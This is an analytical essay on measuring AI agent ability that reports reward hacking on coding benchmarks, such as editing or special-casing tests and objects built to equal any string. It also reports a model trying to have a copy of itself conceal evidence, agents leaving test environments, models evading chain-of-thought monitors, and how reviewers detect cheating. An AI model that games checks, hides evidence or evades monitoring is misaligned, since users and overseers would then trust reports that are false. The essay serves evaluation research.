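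Real suites contain tasks of many lengths, and a model's runs at the longest ones strongly affect where the curve crosses 50%. Counting cheats there as successes removes failures that would have lowered the curve, while discarding them can leave very few runs. If a model cheats in eight of ten runs at a 20-hour task, succeeds honestly in one and fails in one, discarding the cheats gives a success rate of 50% based on two runs, whereas counting them as failures gives 10%. For several informative long tasks, METR had no data left after discarding the cheats. The shorter tasks then largely determined the curve, which helps explain why the upper end of the interval was nearly 900 times the lower end.

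Two of the three treatments also depend on how well the tester detects cheating. If one of the four honest successes in the example was actually an undetected cheat, the 40% should be 30% and the 57% should be 50%. The 70% stays the same because it doesn't depend on detection, but it is the least useful figure for judging ability. METR's 11.3 hours may therefore be too high if the reviewers missed cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, and too low if they flagged honest runs as cheating.

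The human completion times used to calculate the horizons are also uncertain. When ErnestScribbler carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, the horizons' confidence intervals widened by 14%. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide a horizon by 2.3, turning an estimate of 11.3 hours into about 26 or 5. That is a serious error, but it is much smaller than the effect of treating GPT-5.6 Sol's cheats differently.

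The doubling time, or how long it takes the best models' horizons to double, changed much less, by under 10% in every variation. This makes sense because an error in the human times affects every model that attempts the task, so it mostly cancels out. Cheating would not cancel out, since some models cheat far more than others. If newer models cheat more, counting cheats as successes makes progress look faster, and counting them as failures makes it look slower.

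Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. A model can therefore get from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots with the horizons. A plot of cheating runs against task length would also be useful, because it would show whether a model cheats mostly on the tasks it is least likely to be able to do.

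### What a transcript can show about intent

Evaluators can usually tell from a transcript that a pass is not evidence of ability, even if they don't know why the model acted as it did. For example, the transcript may show that the model opened a hidden file and submitted the answer written there. The model's reason matters for predicting what it will do next, such as whether it will look for another loophole after the developers close this one.

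The commands a model runs don't always show how it got its answer. Suppose a model searches a folder for a missing piece of software, comes across a file containing the expected answer and later submits that answer. It may have copied the answer or worked it out. A tester could put a wrong answer in the file and repeat the run. If the model now submits the wrong answer, it is copying. The test that asked a robot for butter instead of soup worked in much the same way.

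The model's written reasoning can be more direct evidence. If the model writes that it plans to read the hidden tests because they decide the score, it is very unlikely to have read them by accident. In 2025, METR studied how far such text could be trusted by checking whether models revealed that they were using a clue. When a model needed written reasoning to use the clue, that reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice. An exploit hidden in a series of submissions probably takes some working out, so a monitor has a good chance of catching it in the text. Copying an answer that is already on the screen may take no written reasoning, so a transcript that shows no sign of copying is only weak evidence that the model didn't copy.

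Evaluators can also question a model about its behaviour afterwards. In June 2025, METR reported on earlier models that exploited its scoring programs or tampered with the test set-up. This was much more common on RE-Bench, where a model could see how the program would score it, than on HCAST. When METR asked the models whether the user wanted this behaviour, they answered no.

Such an answer makes it hard to argue that the model could not tell what the user wanted, but it doesn't show that any such judgement played a part during the run. The question may also lead the model to say no, because people rarely ask whether work was acceptable unless they suspect that it wasn't. Asking the same question about honest runs would show whether the model can tell them from gamed ones or just says no every time.

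Agents can also have odder goals than a high score. METR reported in August 2026 that agents that had left a test environment seemed to be trying mainly to understand how its scorer worked.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring. OpenAI had monitored its internal use of the model, noticed incidents and shared them. It had also refrained from training against the chain of thought, because doing so could have taught the model to hide its intentions. METR argues that if OpenAI can detect cheating, it would probably also detect more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because it might only have learned to avoid detection.

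The argument has some force, since the incidents OpenAI reported included the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. But the number of cheats reviewers caught is weak evidence of how many they missed. One way to find out would be to add transcripts of known cheating to the set under review and count how many the reviewers flag. Without such a check, even a low cheating rate is hard to take as good news, because the model may be hiding its cheating. METR says outsiders would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to resolve this, which ordinary pre-release testing does not provide.

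UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that the testing company Gray Swan measured reward hacking in 25 scenarios and found rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI's own safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. This makes the 0.8% rate weaker evidence that OpenAI has largely fixed the fault that spoiled the measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate may still be accurate, particularly if Gray Swan scored what the models did rather than what they wrote.

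### METR's later tests

Part of the trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol came from automatic scoring. Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, a critique of the whole measure, quotes METR's acknowledgement that a program can score every task in its original suite, which makes the tasks less open-ended and less dependent on judgement. Witkin objects that real work is different. Automatic scoring also gives a model something to exploit, because the scoring program needs a test or an expected answer to check against.

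METR has since used other kinds of task more. Its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five, including a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments that people had rated (METR, 2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones.

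Longer tasks should help to bracket strong models, but testers would still have to choose between the three treatments when a model cheats. Longer tasks probably also give a model more places to look for loopholes.

The open-ended tasks are a bigger change. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to judge. Newsroom America reports that the researchers found none of them useful, while models continued to improve on tasks that a program can check. The design task has no hidden test for a model to find, but a model could still produce a proposal that looks better than it is, just as the robot gripper looked more successful on camera than it was. An expert has to spend time checking for that on every run.

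## ImpossibleBench and agents that do nothing: checking what a pass means

Reviewers could save much of that time if they knew beforehand that no honest run could pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) applies this idea to coding tasks. Each task has a written specification of what a program should do and a set of unit tests, which run the program and compare its output with an expected value. The researchers altered the tests to contradict the specification, so an agent that follows the specification will fail. For example, a specification might describe a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. An agent can pass by adding a line that gives the wrong answer only for 7.

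### Building tasks with no honest solution

Zhong and colleagues started from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming puzzles, and SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs from open-source Python projects. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, wrote the altered tests. In the *one-off* version of a task, the model changed a single expected value, say from 4 to 5. In the *conflicting* version, it kept the original check and added a copy with a different answer, so the program had to return both 4 and 5 for the same input.

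ImpossibleBench checked that its SWE-bench tasks were impossible by running the altered tests on the original developers' fix and on an empty patch, which changes nothing. It discarded any test that either one passed, which removed 8.8% of the one-off tests and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. That left 349 tasks in each version. It could not check its 103 LiveCodeBench tasks this way because that collection has no standard solutions.

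The agents could read and edit the tests, although the instructions prohibited editing. They could submit up to ten times and received feedback on failed tests. ImpossibleBench tested four OpenAI models (including GPT-5 and o3), three Claude models (including Opus 4.1) and the open-source Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

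On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Qwen3-Coder and the Claude models passed mostly by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also used subtler methods, such as recognising a particular test and returning the answer needed to pass it. When one test required a value to equal two different strings, GPT-5 wrapped the value in an object that compared as equal to any string.

Most ordinary tasks have an honest solution, so the 76% doesn't mean that GPT-5 cheats in three-quarters of its ordinary work. It is also weak evidence about published SWE-bench scores, since the standard benchmark hides the tests from the model. When Zhong and colleagues hid theirs, the pass rate on the impossible tasks fell almost to zero. An agent that submits nothing would get the ideal score of 0% on ImpossibleBench, so the researchers also report how well each model does on the original tasks.

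### Which instruction counts

An agent might reasonably treat the tests as the real instructions. Programmers often write a vague description and rely on the tests to specify the details. A test that disagrees with the description may also be more up to date.

Zhong and colleagues' experiments with prompts partly support this objection. Their loosest prompt told the agent to both follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible. It seems harsh to call a pass cheating when the user asked for one. But a second prompt left out the request to pass the tests, and GPT-5 and o3 still passed more than 85% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. The strictest prompt told agents to stop and explain if a test was flawed, and not to write code around it. GPT-5's pass rate fell from 92% under the loosest prompt to 1% under this one, so it had mostly been responding to unclear priorities.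 o3's behavior is much harder to excuse, because it still passed 33% under the strictest prompt.

GPT-5 scored 54% on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks with a strict prompt and 66% with a looser one. The objection is weak for these tasks because the tests contradict each other, so an agent can't defend its program as a faithful reading of them, and no user wants a program that passes by using an object equal to every string.

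Letting agents stop made a larger difference. In the main experiment, agents had to continue for a fixed number of turns, even if they noticed that the task was impossible. When the researchers let them end the run by asking for a person to intervene, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Making the tests read-only worked better on Opus 4.1, which had mostly been editing them, but it did not prevent other ways of cheating.

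In some cases, it is unclear whether a model cheated knowingly. In one task, the agent had to stop a program from using two outdated setting names, but the altered test required an old setting to take priority over its replacement. Claude Opus 4.1 followed the test and described this as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues say they can't tell whether it had misunderstood the task or made up an excuse. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that when asked about their own attempted cheating, models called it wrong less than half the time, and that some may have misunderstood what was allowed.

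A program that passes an impossible task almost never does what the specification describes, whatever the agent's reasons for writing it. The rare exceptions are programs that pass tests the agent has not seen. Zhong and colleagues attribute most of these passes to solutions general enough to accommodate unexpected tests.

### Newer models on impossible tasks

By autumn 2026, cheating rates differed much more between developers' models. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes a study in which Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 runs at impossible coding tasks and reported the contradictory test in 238 of them. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its 120 runs, and Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120. These rates are not directly comparable with those of 2025, since the tasks and instructions may differ. But they show that stronger models don't necessarily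 cheat more, although Zhong and colleagues' results had suggested that they do.

GPT-5.6 never edited the test file, so making it read-only would not have helped. Asking models what they would do could not replace observing what they did. In a companion study, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the shortcut in none of 200 written dilemmas.

Zero cheats in 240 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%, assuming the runs were independent. The result also applies only to cheating on contradictory tests. *ProgramBench* (2026) tests whether models can rebuild existing programs from scratch. When its developers gave models internet access and told them not to cheat, a panel of AI judges flagged 21% of the tasks for Claude Opus 4.6 and 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, mostly for looking up the original source code. Anthropic may have fixed this since those older models, but contradictory tests would not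 show whether it has.

Studies disagree about whether models cheat more on hard tasks, which matters for deciding how to count cheating runs like those METR found. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easy tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which covers eight models and twenty tasks, found that more models tended to try cheating on harder tasks. Both findings may be right, because an agent has more reason to cheat on a solvable task when it can't find the honest solution. No ImpossibleBench task has an honest solution, so difficulty doesn't add that reason, and an easy program is probably easier to rig.

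*Coding or Cheating?* ran each model only three times per task, so it can easily miss occasional cheating. A model that cheats in 20% of its runs has a 51% chance of not cheating in any of the three. The study also set aside one supposed sign of cheating, which every model showed on one task, because it looked more like ordinary engineering.

### An agent that does nothing

Testers can also check a benchmark by running an agent that makes no attempt at the task. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried this on τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer requests for an airline or a shop, in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. The scorer compares the company's database at the end of the conversation with the correct final state, and sometimes checks whether the agent's reply contains certain text.

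In some tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged, but so does doing nothing. Zhu and colleagues' do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and only 6% of the shop tasks. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed fewer of the airline tasks, about 35%. Another agent, which output all the data so that its reply would contain any required text, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the shop tasks.

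This floor makes an ordinary score hard to interpret. *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard page at Princeton University, lists a score of 56% for an agent using OpenAI's o4-mini, which means the agent passed 28 of the 50 airline tasks. The do-nothing agent passed 19, so the other 31 require some action or answer. The o4-mini agent could have passed anywhere from 9 to 28 of those 31, depending on how many of the 19 it also passed.

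| No-change tasks passed | Other tasks passed | Success on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 19 | 9 of 31 | 29% |
| 10 of 19 | 18 of 31 | 58% |
| 0 of 19 | 28 of 31 | 90% |

A common correction subtracts the floor and rescales what remains:

(*S* − *f*) ÷ (1 − *f*)

where *S* is the score and *f* is the floor. Here it gives (0.56 − 0.38) ÷ 0.62, or 29%, the figure in the top row. That assumes the agent passed every no-change task, but a real agent can fail one by granting a refund it should have refused. The GPT-4o agent scored below the floor, so it must have failed at least some of them. For the shop tasks, where the floor is 6%, a score of 56% would mean a success rate of between 53% and 60% on the rest, so the uncertainty would hardly matter.

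The do-nothing agent's score matters even more if the benchmark measures reliability. τ-bench also reports the chance that an agent passes the same task in all of several tries. An agent with a 70% chance of passing each task would score 24% over four tries, while the do-nothing agent would still score 38% because it does the same thing every time.

Zhu and colleagues recommend making the correct final state complex enough that trivial behaviour is unlikely to reach it. Sierra, the company that makes τ-bench, took this approach in a successor, τ²-bench. *Benchmarking agents in collaborative real-world scenarios* explains that every completed task now measurably changes the simulated system, so an agent can no longer pass by doing nothing. But a customer-service agent's job includes refusing forbidden refunds, which leaves the system unchanged, and a test should cover that too.

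A benchmark could require the agent to record its refusal and the reason in the database. Alternatively, it could pair each forbidden request with a nearly identical permitted one and award a pass only if the agent handles both correctly. An agent that does nothing would then score zero, as would one that grants every refund.

The same Princeton site's *Benchmark* page also lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answer keys. A cleaned version keeps the other 26, but someone would need to run the do-nothing agent on them to find out how many it still passes.

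### Correct programs that fail

Faulty scoring can also hide ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI chose problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and at least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the audited problems.

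In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. In one case, they required a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so an agent that fixed the bug with a differently named function would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description didn't mention. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three.

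The 59.4% comes to about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The share of faulty problems among the other 362 is probably much lower, since OpenAI had selected problems that o3 often failed. If no model could honestly pass the 82, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so the leading models may have been close to that limit without being able to fix every bug.

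OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that seemed almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had recalled the setting from the software's release notes. These problems had accidentally become similar to ImpossibleBench tasks, where a pass suggests that the model used information from outside the description. The model was not necessarily gaming the test, since it may just have recalled material from its training data. But 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the leading models had gained in the previous six months.

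Some tests were also too lenient. Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis that found agents could pass about 5% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks without a correct fix. A single score can therefore include both kinds of error, which may not cancel out.

Zhu and colleagues suggest a correction for BIRD, a benchmark for writing database queries, in which about 11.65% of a sample of reference answers were wrong. If *e* is the share of wrong reference answers and *p*₀ is the reported success rate, they estimate the true rate as

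*p* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*) × *p*₀

This lowers the best system's score from 74.9% to 69.1%, which seems plausible, but raises the weakest system's from 6.3% to 16.5%. The formula assumes that a wrong reference answer always reverses the correct grade, so it treats a system that fails such a task as having been right, when a weak system could easily have been wrong as well. For the audited SWE-bench problems, where *e* is 59.4%, the formula would give a model a higher estimate the fewer problems it passed, so someone has to repair the tests instead.

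Repairing a benchmark can change a model's score even when the model's work stays the same. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that a later OpenAI audit found serious faults there too. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) presents a repaired version with 642 tasks. The old scoring program could not install its hidden tests if an agent had edited one of the same files. Claude Opus 5 and another model lost 44 runs between them for this reason, and lost none with the new program.

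Leading models now pass about 99% of the repaired tasks, and each task has been passed by at least one of them. The developers take this as independent confirmation that every task is solvable. It is good evidence if the models passed honestly, but the ImpossibleBench results show that a pass alone can't establish that they did. A known correct solution that passes the tests would be better evidence.

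### One model, two harnesses

Even when every pass is genuine, the score may depend on the harness as well as the model. The harness carries out the model's commands and can also determine how much of the model's earlier work is available to it on the next turn. On ARC-AGI-3, changing the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's best score from 62.7% to 99.9%.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses its testers used in September 2026. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the visible notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses features designed by OpenAI to also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long conversations.

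The two best scores came from different reasoning settings, which could explain part of the gap, but the full results suggest that the harness mattered much more.

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Neither score is evidence of gaming by itself. The adapter preserves what Astra has already worked out and, as ARC Prize describes it, doesn't supply answers to the games. Human players also remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so the test with the adapter may be the more natural one. In that test, Astra at its maximum setting used fewer actions than the typical human tester on 96% of levels, which would be unlikely if it were trying moves at random. Someone looking for gaming would have to check the recordings for other evidence, such as a bug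 that let the model skip a level.

The Standard score is better for comparing models because every model uses the same harness. The adapter's score is more useful to someone who will use Astra with OpenAI's own features. Each score measures the model and harness together, just as a robot's result depends on both the robot and its human operator.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on the same harness, which is still a very large improvement.

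A harness can affect how often a model cheats as well as how well it performs. Zhong and colleagues found that giving models more tools increased both their success on ordinary SWE-bench tasks and their cheating on the impossible ones.

### What a benchmark report should disclose

Before readers can treat a score as a measure of task ability, they need to know

- the exact model, reasoning setting, harness and tools, and how many tries the agent had;
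- the instructions, including whether the agent could stop, and which files and websites it could reach;
- what simple agents score on the same tasks, for example by doing nothing or outputting everything;
- how often the scorer rejects correct work or accepts incorrect work, and how the developers estimated this;
- how reviewers looked for cheating, what share of known cheats they catch, and how they counted the runs they flagged; and
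- the margin of error, and separate results for tasks that require action and tasks that require a refusal.

Most developers fell far short of this standard in 2025. Only one of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed came with a result for a trivial agent. Such a test can take little effort and expose flaws. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% by overwriting the tests with one that always passes. The developers had put the tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could replace its contents without the password.

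When Zhong and colleagues used Claude models to review successful runs at the impossible SWE-bench tasks, the models detected 42% to 65% of the cheats. The number of runs a reviewer flags may therefore be well below the number that cheated. If a reviewer that catches 60% of cheats flags 12 runs in 100, the true number is probably about 20, assuming no false alarms.

Developers should also correct old scores when their checks improve. Anthropic (2026) lowered a published score for Claude Opus 4.6 from 53.1% to 53.0% after a better detection system flagged three more cases of cheating. The change is too small to affect most comparisons, but readers now know that the earlier check missed some cases.

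The Princeton leaderboard offers agent transcripts for download in encrypted form, which should make it harder for the answers to end up in training data. Anyone able to decrypt them could check whether an agent that left a customer's booking unchanged had looked up the ticket first.
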